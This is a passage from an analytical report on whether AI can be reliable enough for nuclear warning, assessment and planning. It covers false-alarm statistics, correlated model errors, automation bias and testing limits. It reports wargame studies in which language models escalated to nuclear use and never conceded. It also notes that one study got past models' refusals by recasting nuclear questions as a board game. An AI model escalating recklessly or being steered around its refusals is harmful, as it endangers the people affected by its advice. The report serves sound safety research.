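| Satellite system alone | 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999 | 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 | 0.000999 ÷ 0.100999 ≈ 1% |
| Satellite and radar, fully independent | 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000998 | 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 | 0.000998 ÷ 0.001008 ≈ 99% |
| Satellite and radar, with 1% of the satellite system's false alarms shared | ≈ 0.000998 | (0.1 × 0.01) + 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101 | 0.000998 ÷ 0.002008 ≈ 50% |

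With the satellite system alone, a false alarm comes about once in ten years and a true one about once in a thousand years. Only about one alarm in a hundred is therefore real, and perfect detection would hardly change that. Requiring an independent radar to confirm the alarm reduces false alarms to one in 100,000 years, but it also doubles the share of attacks missed, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500.

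Shared errors undo most of this gain. If one fusion model processes both feeds and causes 1 in 100 of the satellite system's false alarms to also appear on the radar, a confirmed false alarm would occur about once in a thousand years, as often as a real attack. A confirmed warning to the president would then have no better than an even chance of being true.

The results also depend heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. The three shares fall to about 0.1, 91 and 9 per cent if that chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, and rise to about 9, 99.9 and 91 per cent if it is 1 in 100. A leader would therefore have much more reason to believe the same equipment in a severe crisis than in a quiet year, provided that the crisis was real.

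Cold War records suggest that the assumed number of events is realistic and the assumed error rate is optimistic. According to Barrett and colleagues, the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, apparently not counting routine ones. It held either zero or two threat assessment conferences in each of those years. If each threat assessment conference counts as a false alarm, the imaginary system, with one false alarm in ten years, does far better than the real one did. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's false-alarm data to estimate that, under a launch-on-warning policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

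### How little overlap it takes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two systems make the same mistake, whether by chance or through a common-cause failure:

Joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated. If both rates are 1 in 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 produces the 50 per cent result in the example. For a confirmed alarm to be true 90 per cent of the time, the correlation would have to be about 0.001.

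Language models fall far short of that. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 of them judge the same factual claims, and in one set of measurements found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In the example, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that only about 4 per cent of confirmed alarms were true. Infrared and radar data differ far more than two models' readings of one sentence, so real sensors should be much less correlated. But their correlation would have to be hundreds of times lower to preserve most of the benefit, and a shared fusion model would make that harder to achieve.

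Buying the second model from another developer offers less protection than it seems to. When the same study paired models from different families, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models than among weak ones. Accurate models also make fewer errors, so the total number of shared mistakes can still fall as models improve, even though it becomes less safe to assume that their errors are independent.

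Combining many models does not solve the problem either. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 hard mathematics questions to 67 models, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2 per cent). The rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3 per cent. The size of that gap is uncertain because so few questions are involved, but a vote cannot produce a right answer that no model gave. A vote can also fail when some models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

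Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components unless evidence shows that they fail independently. For nuclear warning, that evidence would have to cover the training data, the software, the power supply and the communication links as well as the sensors.

Intelligence assessments can create another common cause. Barrett and colleagues quote the analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence in an attack. Under that rule, intelligence could substitute for one of the two sensor types. Barrett and colleagues assume that these Cold War procedures still apply, which outsiders cannot confirm.

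If they do apply, an AI error about intent could weaken the check on missile detection. Suppose a mistaken assessment keeps "strategic warning" switched on for 30 days, the length of time American forces stayed on raised alert during the Cuban missile crisis. A false alarm from either the satellite system or the radar would then be enough to pass the check. At the assumed error rates, the chance of that happening within the 30 days is about 1 in 60. If both sensors still had to agree, and their errors were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 1.2 million.

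### What a confidence score should show

In the example of 1,000 events a year, a well-calibrated alarm from the satellite system alone would show about 1 per cent confidence that the attack is real. A display reading "99.9 per cent" would be showing the share of real attacks that the system detects, which an officer could easily mistake for the probability that this alarm is real.

Testers usually group a model's answers by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average can hide a confident false alarm. Over ten years, the example system would judge 10,000 events. Suppose it correctly dismissed 9,999 of them with complete confidence and wrongly reported an attack once, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Its average calibration error would be only about 0.01 percentage points,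 even though its one alarm was false. A calibration requirement for warning should therefore apply to the alarms separately.

A well-calibrated system may also be unable to tell an attack from a false alarm. In the example, a system that gave every event a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated but would never distinguish a missile from a cloud. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, the chance that a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one.

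The correct confidence in a warning also changes with the political situation. An alarm from the satellite system multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10,000, but the result depends on someone's estimate of the odds before the alarm. If the software bases that estimate on intelligence reports, and officers then raise the result because they have read the same reports, that evidence is counted twice. The display should therefore show the strength of the sensor evidence and the assumed starting odds separately.

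### Detecting a launch and judging intent

If a warning system reports incoming missiles, it will be clear within about half an hour whether the report was right. That is too late to help the president decide, but testers can use such outcomes to score the system on every test flight and space launch it observes. The task is also made easier by physics. Probasco and colleagues contrast predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which follows well-understood laws, with predicting what people will do.

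There may be no such answer for intent. An opponent's leader may not yet have decided whether to attack, in which case even perfect intelligence could not show whether an attack will come. Probasco and colleagues compare this to a coin toss, where a thousand earlier tosses show the odds but not the next result. Past cases are also scarce. Researchers trying to predict uprisings have at most hundreds of examples, and no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack.

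The warning itself can also change the outcome. If American forces go on alert and the feared attack never comes, the alert may have deterred it, or the opponent may never have planned one. Scoring the assessment as either a false alarm or a success could therefore be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin considers AI less suited to judging intent than to tasks with a clear right answer. That view is sound as a point about testing, even if a model turns out to judge intent better than people do.

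Reliability is still meaningful here if testers examine the parts of an assessment that can be checked. They can check that each factual claim matches its source. They can ask the model for forecasts that events will soon settle, such as whether the launchers will return to base within two weeks, and measure its calibration on those. They can also present the same evidence in a different order, which should not change the judgement, and then add strong contrary evidence, which should change it. A model that passed these tests would have shown that it uses evidence carefully. Testers would still be assuming that its skill at forecasting troop movements carried over to forecasting nuclear war.

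Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that can detect some of a model's errors without the tester knowing the right answers. The tester gives the model two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "this movement is part of an exercise" and "this movement is not part of an exercise". If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one. In their worked example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of these they also accept the true claim, which reveals the error. In the other four they reject the true claim, and the check cannot distinguish these consistent errors from correct answers.

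The wording of an assessment also matters. Probasco and colleagues prefer reporting that unrest followed "in 90% of cases where indicators X, Y, and Z were observed" to stating only that there is a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. With the first wording, the commander can see what the number is based on. An honest writer could not describe the chance of a nuclear attack this way, because there are no cases to count. If an AI system still produced a precise percentage, it would be presenting a judgement as if it were a measurement.

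### Ranking options

Advice about what to do is harder still to score, because ranking options requires value judgements as well as predictions. In an invented example, a limited strike has a 60 per cent chance of ending a conflict and a 10 per cent chance of starting a wider nuclear war, while waiting has a 40 per cent chance of ending the conflict and a 4 per cent chance of a wider war. If a wider war is three times as bad as ending the conflict is good, the strike scores 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 and waiting scores 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. If it is four times as bad, the strike scores 0.20 and waiting scores 0.24. The recommendation reverses although the predictions stay the same, and nobody could determine the correct weight from test data.

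The outcome of a decision would not settle whether the AI that informed it was reliable, because nobody sees the results of the options the president rejected, and a good decision can end badly.

Testers can check whether the planning tool is sound. Each option should be physically possible with the forces available, and the arithmetic should be right. The options should include waiting and talking to the opponent. Changing the order of the options should not change their ranking. Above all, the tool should show which value judgements drive its recommendation and how much they would have to change before another option ranked first. A recommendation is reliable in this sense if it follows correctly from stated facts and values, but the president still has to choose the values.

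### Requirements by function

The table below sets out what AI would have to achieve in each function. The last column is derived from the arguments above, not from any government's rules.

| Function | Decision it informs | Worst error | Time to check | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether to call a conference and alert the president | A false attack that both kinds of sensor appear to confirm | Minutes | Separate limits on false alarms, missed attacks and shared errors; a time limit for clearing alarms; sensor displays that bypass the AI |
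| Assessment | Whether an opponent is preparing to attack, and whether to raise the alert level | A mistaken belief in a coming attack, which makes a later false alarm credible | Hours to weeks, but minutes after a reported launch | Calibration on forecasts that events will settle; traceable sources; competing explanations; no use as a substitute for a sensor |
| Option planning | Which responses the president sees | A missing option, or a badly wrong estimate of the consequences | Months in peacetime, less than an hour in some crises | Correct facts and arithmetic; a stable ranking; visible value judgements; waiting always on the list |
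| Message handling | None, since it carries out a decision already made | A valid order that never arrives, or a forged one that a crew accepts | Seconds to minutes | The existing tests of crews and radio links, plus a limit on forged messages accepted and trials on a damaged network |
| Maintenance | When to repair equipment, and whether to believe a sensor | A faulty warning sensor certified as healthy | Days to months, but minutes if officers consult it during an alarm | Comparison with actual part failures; an independent check before anyone uses the result to judge a live warning |

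## How reliable have AI models and the people checking them proved?

Because researchers outside government cannot test AI inside a working nuclear command network, they have put language models through simulated crises and recorded which actions they selected. They have also measured how often people accept wrong advice from a machine. Some of the results are alarming, but they depend heavily on the design of the tests.

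### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, picking their actions from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to all-out nuclear war.

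At least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, and the level of strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances, counting its game against itself as two.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
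| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when the scenario set a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in only one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. This result is relevant because a president facing a missile warning would also have a deadline. But the scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in other ways too, and Payne acknowledges that those differences may explain part of the change.

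Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something or surrendering, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions.

The games also tested whether a model could predict an opponent's next move, which any assessment of intent requires. Forecasts were fairly accurate in games without a deadline but sometimes failed badly at the end of games with one. On the last turn of one game, Gemini 3 Flash predicted a large conventional attack on the grounds that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. The earlier turns had supported Gemini's forecast, and human analysts could easily have made the same mistake.

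### How the rules encouraged escalation

Payne's scoring gave a model that played to win a reason to escalate. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. None of the victory conditions counted deaths. The rules did not force every model to escalate, however, as GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the games without deadlines.

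Payne also added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher, never a lower one. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 of these accidents, or about 7 per cent of all actions. The accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, the two listed for GPT-5.2 in the table. Payne reports this, but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the top of the ladder, which those two games do not show.

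The same critique objects to the 95 per cent figure because no model took actions at the tactical level or above more than 11 per cent of the time. Both figures can be right, since a game counts towards the 95 per cent if it includes even one such action. The share of games is arguably more relevant here because nuclear weapons cannot be recalled once launched.

Payne's label is a bigger problem because it counts any action above a certain point on the ladder as tactical nuclear use, and a threat of strategic attack is above that point. A player who went straight to such a threat would therefore appear to count as having used a nuclear weapon, even though it had not fired one. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a strategic threat because it was "staying below actual nuclear use".

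*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that the models' training data may also explain the escalation. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that no model can learn from. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

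### Asking the same question again

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, put five earlier models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five also escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common overall.

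*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give a president free-form advice during a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They ran 20 simulations for each model and collected 20 answers in each. They scored every pair of answers for inconsistency, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping words for synonyms typically produced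 a score of 0.08, while changing the meaning of a text produced 0.37. All five models' scores were high enough to show that their advice varied in meaning as well as wording, and some pairs of answers had almost nothing in common.

In August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* reported the largest test of consistency so far, with about 380,000 answers from eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 questions. They asked each model every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

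The models gave the same answer all five times on 43 per cent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini. A model that gave its usual answer 84 per cent of the time on every question would produce five matching answers about as often, so the models were far from choosing at random. But on 24 per cent of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some of its five answers and something milder in others, and an adviser who asked only once would not see that variation.

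Consistent models were not necessarily more cautious. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use about 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different forces and doctrines.

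The benchmark has two limitations. The researchers did not put the questions to human experts, who might also disagree with one another or change their minds. The fixed list of options also forced some answers. When the researchers repeated a sample of the escalation questions with "None of the above" added, models picked it 19 per cent of the time, often to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

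### Changing the wording or the language

Developers build some randomness into how a language model chooses its words. Reducing it makes the model more likely to give the same answer when asked the same question again, but that would hide the inconsistency without removing its cause. Shrivastava and colleagues set the randomness to zero and reworded their questions without changing the meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than the randomness had.

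Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found even larger effects from changing the language. Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the final move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate, and ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. The instructions stated that the models' leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

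When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese runs. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Adding a sentence that told the model to do all its reasoning in English raised that English rate from 40 to 93 per cent. When the same English question instead came with an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent.

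Using a language other than English did not always make models more cautious. When its side was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs, 13 per cent of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

Touchent deliberately designed an extreme game in which launching guaranteed victory at no risk, and described it to the models as a board game because several refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The launch rates therefore cannot predict what a model would advise in a real crisis. The differences between languages are more informative, because the military situation was the same in each. If two allied governments gave the same model the same evidence in different languages, they could receive opposite advice.

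Framing also mattered in a test of newer models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland played by eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more often when the instructions emphasised coercion, though by different amounts. Some change was reasonable, because the instructions altered the situation as well as the wording.

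The models of 2026 were still sensitive to wording, although they were much more capable than those of 2024. The tests differ too much to show whether this sensitivity has decreased. By December 2026, developers had released more capable models than the ones in these studies, and anyone considering a current model for nuclear work would need to run new tests on it.

High scores in other fields are a poor guide to how the newer models would perform in nuclear command and control. Language models have improved very quickly at mathematics and programming, where developers can check proofs and programs to train the models and testers can check them to count errors. A recommendation about whether to raise an alert has no agreed right answer, so a model could solve very hard mathematical problems and still give unstable advice in a crisis.

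### Limits of the wargame evidence

None of these games tested software that detects missiles. A classifier that processes infrared data takes no written instructions, so their wording cannot affect its answers. It will normally give the same answer to the same input unless someone changes it. Its likely weaknesses are events unlike its training data and inputs that an opponent has designed to fool it, and a wargame between language models tests neither.

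There is very little public evidence on those weaknesses. Published accounts of NORAD's Pathfinder and Northrop Grumman's track filter give no rates of false alarms or missed launches, no calibration results, and no record of how the software performed against a team trying to deceive it. Test results for image models on ordinary photographs would be a weak substitute, because a warning system uses different sensors and faces a different opponent. Without better data, an outsider cannot tell whether the classifiers are good enough.

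The games are also weak evidence of how leaders would act. Panda and Reddie argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement, and that replacing the players with language models only produces information about the models. A president would bring experience, fear and political responsibility to the decision, and would normally hear from several advisers. The games are most relevant to a planning tool or an assistant that drafts assessments, since such software would use the same kind of model. But its developers would add their own instructions, documents and checks, which could make the advice better or worse.

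### How many errors get past the reviewers?

Governments that promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are relying on people to catch what the software gets wrong. How much protection this gives depends on two numbers:

Uncaught error rate = AI error rate × chance that people accept an AI error

If an AI system is wrong once in 100 cases and its reviewers accept one in ten of its errors, an error gets through once in 1,000 cases. The two rates are linked, because people check a system less carefully once they trust it. The invented figures below show the effect.

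| Arrangement | AI errors per 10,000 cases | Share that reviewers accept | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre AI, wary reviewers | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Much better AI, trusting reviewers | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Much better AI, trusting reviewers with no time to check | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The better AI makes one-tenth as many errors, but the people checking it lose most of that gain by trusting it too much, and the rest by acting too quickly to check a second sensor or call another command post.

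Reviewers can also reject correct answers. Suppose the reviewers in the second row wrongly overturn one in 500 of the AI's 9,990 correct answers. They would add about 20 errors and remove only two, so the final error rate would be about 28 in 10,000, compared with 10 in 10,000 without review. Review would still be worth having if it caught the most dangerous errors, such as a false report of an attack, and mostly added harmless ones.

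### Testing people who receive AI advice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias can erode a person's ability to control an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn tested for this bias in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by looking at the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those who knew least tended to distrust it slightly, and those who knew most were better at judging when to use it.

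In a later version of the experiment, wrong AI advice misled future officers less often than it misled the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. These figures cover the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, and adjust for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

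The chance that an AI error would get past a cadet was probably higher than 8.3 per cent. That figure includes only cadets who changed their answer to match the wrong advice, and leaves out any who had already made the same mistake and so were unlikely to catch the AI's. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. If they did equally well in the trials, and kept their wrong answers in the other 23 per cent of cases because the AI agreed with them, about 31 per cent of the AI's errors would have got through.

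The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement, and in ordinary life it would be, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether a particular piece of advice was right. An official certificate for a nuclear warning system could similarly make officers more willing to accept both its correct answers and its errors.

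Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure appears to include people who had answered correctly from the start and had no reason to switch. Only about half the advice was correct, so taken literally the figure would imply that people rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

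The experiment cannot show how duty officers would behave in a nuclear crisis. The cadets were students who received a little course credit and faced no consequences for mistakes. The researchers also tested only wrong advice, not the absence of a warning, so the study provides no estimate of how often officers would notice that an AI filter had discarded a real missile track.

Training may have helped the cadets, since West Point teaches its students about AI and its limits. The comparison cannot prove this, because the academy also selects its students, and the public survey took place three years earlier, before ChatGPT became widely used. Experience with a good system could undo some of any benefit. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

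### The *Vincennes* and a correct reading

People can also make a disastrous decision by disregarding correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. The US Navy's investigation supports only a narrower claim, that the system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing when crew members reported that it was descending. A climb is evidence that an aircraft is not diving to attack, but it does not show that the aircraft is civilian.

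On either account, the crew had better information on their screens than they used. More accurate sensors or software might not have saved the airliner. A clearer display might have helped, as might a rule requiring someone to read the altitude aloud from the screen before the captain gave permission to fire.

The case also complicates the lesson of the Cold War false alarms. Officers were right to distrust their displays in 1979 and 1980, but a rule always to trust human judgement over the machine would have failed in 1988. In a nuclear crisis, officers who had spent days expecting an attack might wrongly dismiss an AI system that correctly reported no launch.

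### The Minab school strike

The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 raised the same questions about machines and the people who check them, which investigators have not yet publicly answered. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

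The dispute about AI concerns the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool made by Palantir. It combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that, before 2026, an American army corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the war against Iran, American commanders reportedly got information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

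In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation of a strike on an Iranian school, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline is overstated, because AI was only one of several causes the officials named and the Pentagon had not published any finding. EconoTimes also cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

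Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but that a human had made the final decision. This was his opinion rather than the result of an inquiry.

These statements may all be true. Software can process an old image exactly as designed and still recommend striking a building whose use has changed. A person can then approve the recommendation without finding a newer image. In that case the software would have worked, a human would have made the decision, and relying on the software would still have contributed to the deaths. Whether to call this an AI error depends on whether the system was supposed to keep the target data up to date.

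The official inquiry could settle some of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded in July that the Pentagon release its findings. The Pentagon had not done so by 26 November, when Newsweek published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

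Even a full account of the Minab strike would describe only one failure. To estimate the rate of uncaught errors, investigators would also need to know how many targets Maven recommended during the war, how many were wrong, and how many of the wrong ones reviewers rejected. The Pentagon has not published any of those numbers.

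## Can very high reliability be demonstrated before use?

Tests on cadets and language models can measure frequent errors. In nuclear warning, the worst errors should be so rare that testers may never see one, so it is important to know what a test without failures can prove.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

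| Claim | Clean trials needed | Time in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 false alarm in 10,000 events | 30,000 events | 30 years at 1,000 events a year |
| Fewer than 1 missed launch in 1,000 | 3,000 launches | 10 years at 300 launches a year |
| Less than 1 accidental nuclear launch in 10 million years | 30 million system-years | 30 million years for one system |

A system that meets the standard can easily fail the test. If it actually raised false alarms at a rate of 1 in 20,000 events, half the rate allowed, it would still have a 78 per cent chance of raising at least one in 30,000 events. A tester who saw exactly one false alarm would need about 47,000 events in total to support the same claim.

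The same arithmetic shows that the historical record is weak evidence of very high reliability. In about 80 years, no country has launched a nuclear weapon by accident. If each year counts as one trial, the accident rate is probably below 4 per cent a year, which still allows one accident every few decades. Forces, computers and procedures also changed repeatedly, so the years are not trials of a single system.

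Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for some period without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must be almost certain before the test begins that the program will run for a million hours without failing.

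### Testing faster than real time

The best-known pessimistic argument is Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considers an aircraft flight-control program that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

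Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A flight computer processes ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot easily run it much faster than in real use. Missile warning could qualify for the exception, because 1,000 ambiguous events a year is only about three a day. If a computer could replay each event in a tenth of a second, it would process 30,000 events, or 30 years' worth, in 50 minutes. A thousand computers could simulate 30 million years of such events in about five weeks, but this would test only the classifier, not the people who act on its output.

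Computing time is therefore no longer the main obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 review of their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the doubt was now whether anyone can trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer was right. They also rejected the idea of a fixed limit on what testing can show, since a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system are much easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

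Testers could avoid much of the simulation for false alarms by replaying real sensor records. The Space-Based Infrared System has been in service since 2011, so at 1,000 events a year its archive would hold about 15,000 events. If a model raised no false alarms on them, testers could conclude that its false-alarm rate was below 1 in 5,000 events. This result would be useful as long as the developers had not trained or adjusted the model on the same records.

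An archive also needs to show what kind of error each failure was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied records that show when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Even assessors who tried to allow for the missing detail could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. In missile warning, four failures would be a very low rate if they were false alarms in 50,000 harmless events, but 4 per cent if they were misses in 100 launches.

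### Why simulated attacks are weaker evidence

Nobody has sensor records of a large nuclear attack, so testers have to simulate one. This means guessing how many missiles would fly, which decoys they would carry, and which radars the enemy would jam or destroy first. If those guesses are wrong, more runs make the reliability estimate more precise but don't correct the resulting error.

Simulated attacks also tend to resemble one another. Suppose engineers write 50 attack scenarios and produce 30,000 variations by changing the weather and launch times. If the model handles every variation of a scenario the same way, the test has only 50 independent trials. The upper bound on the miss rate is then 3/50, or 6 per cent, instead of 1 in 10,000. A model trained on the same simulator may also have learned features of simulated missiles that real ones lack.

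Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what an assessor can conclude when tests may be related in this way. In some cases, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few. This makes sense if a long run of successes suggests that the tests were repeating one another. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system gains nothing from testing it, because even good results eventually reduce that confidence.

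### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. If developers updated a warning model every year and relied only on live events, each version would face at most about 1,000 events. The best possible bound would then be 3 in 1,000, thirty times weaker than the claim in the first row of the table.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this older engineering tradition to machine learning and argues that the concepts still hold but almost every step becomes harder. A reliability claim has to specify which changes would require a new assessment and describe the users, because the same model can fail at different rates for different groups.

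Zhao illustrates the statistical part with an invented customer-service model. The operator will accept it only if the upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5 per cent of conversations. The test gives an estimate of 1.8 per cent and an upper bound of 2.9 per cent, so the operator should not accept the model, even though the estimate is below the limit. A nuclear programme that reported only estimates would not show whether the upper bound was also low enough.

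Replaying the archive after each update would recover some of the lost evidence. But if developers adjust the model after seeing the results, they gradually fit it to the test, so someone outside the development team would have to hold the records. Replay also cannot show how a new model performs with a new sensor.

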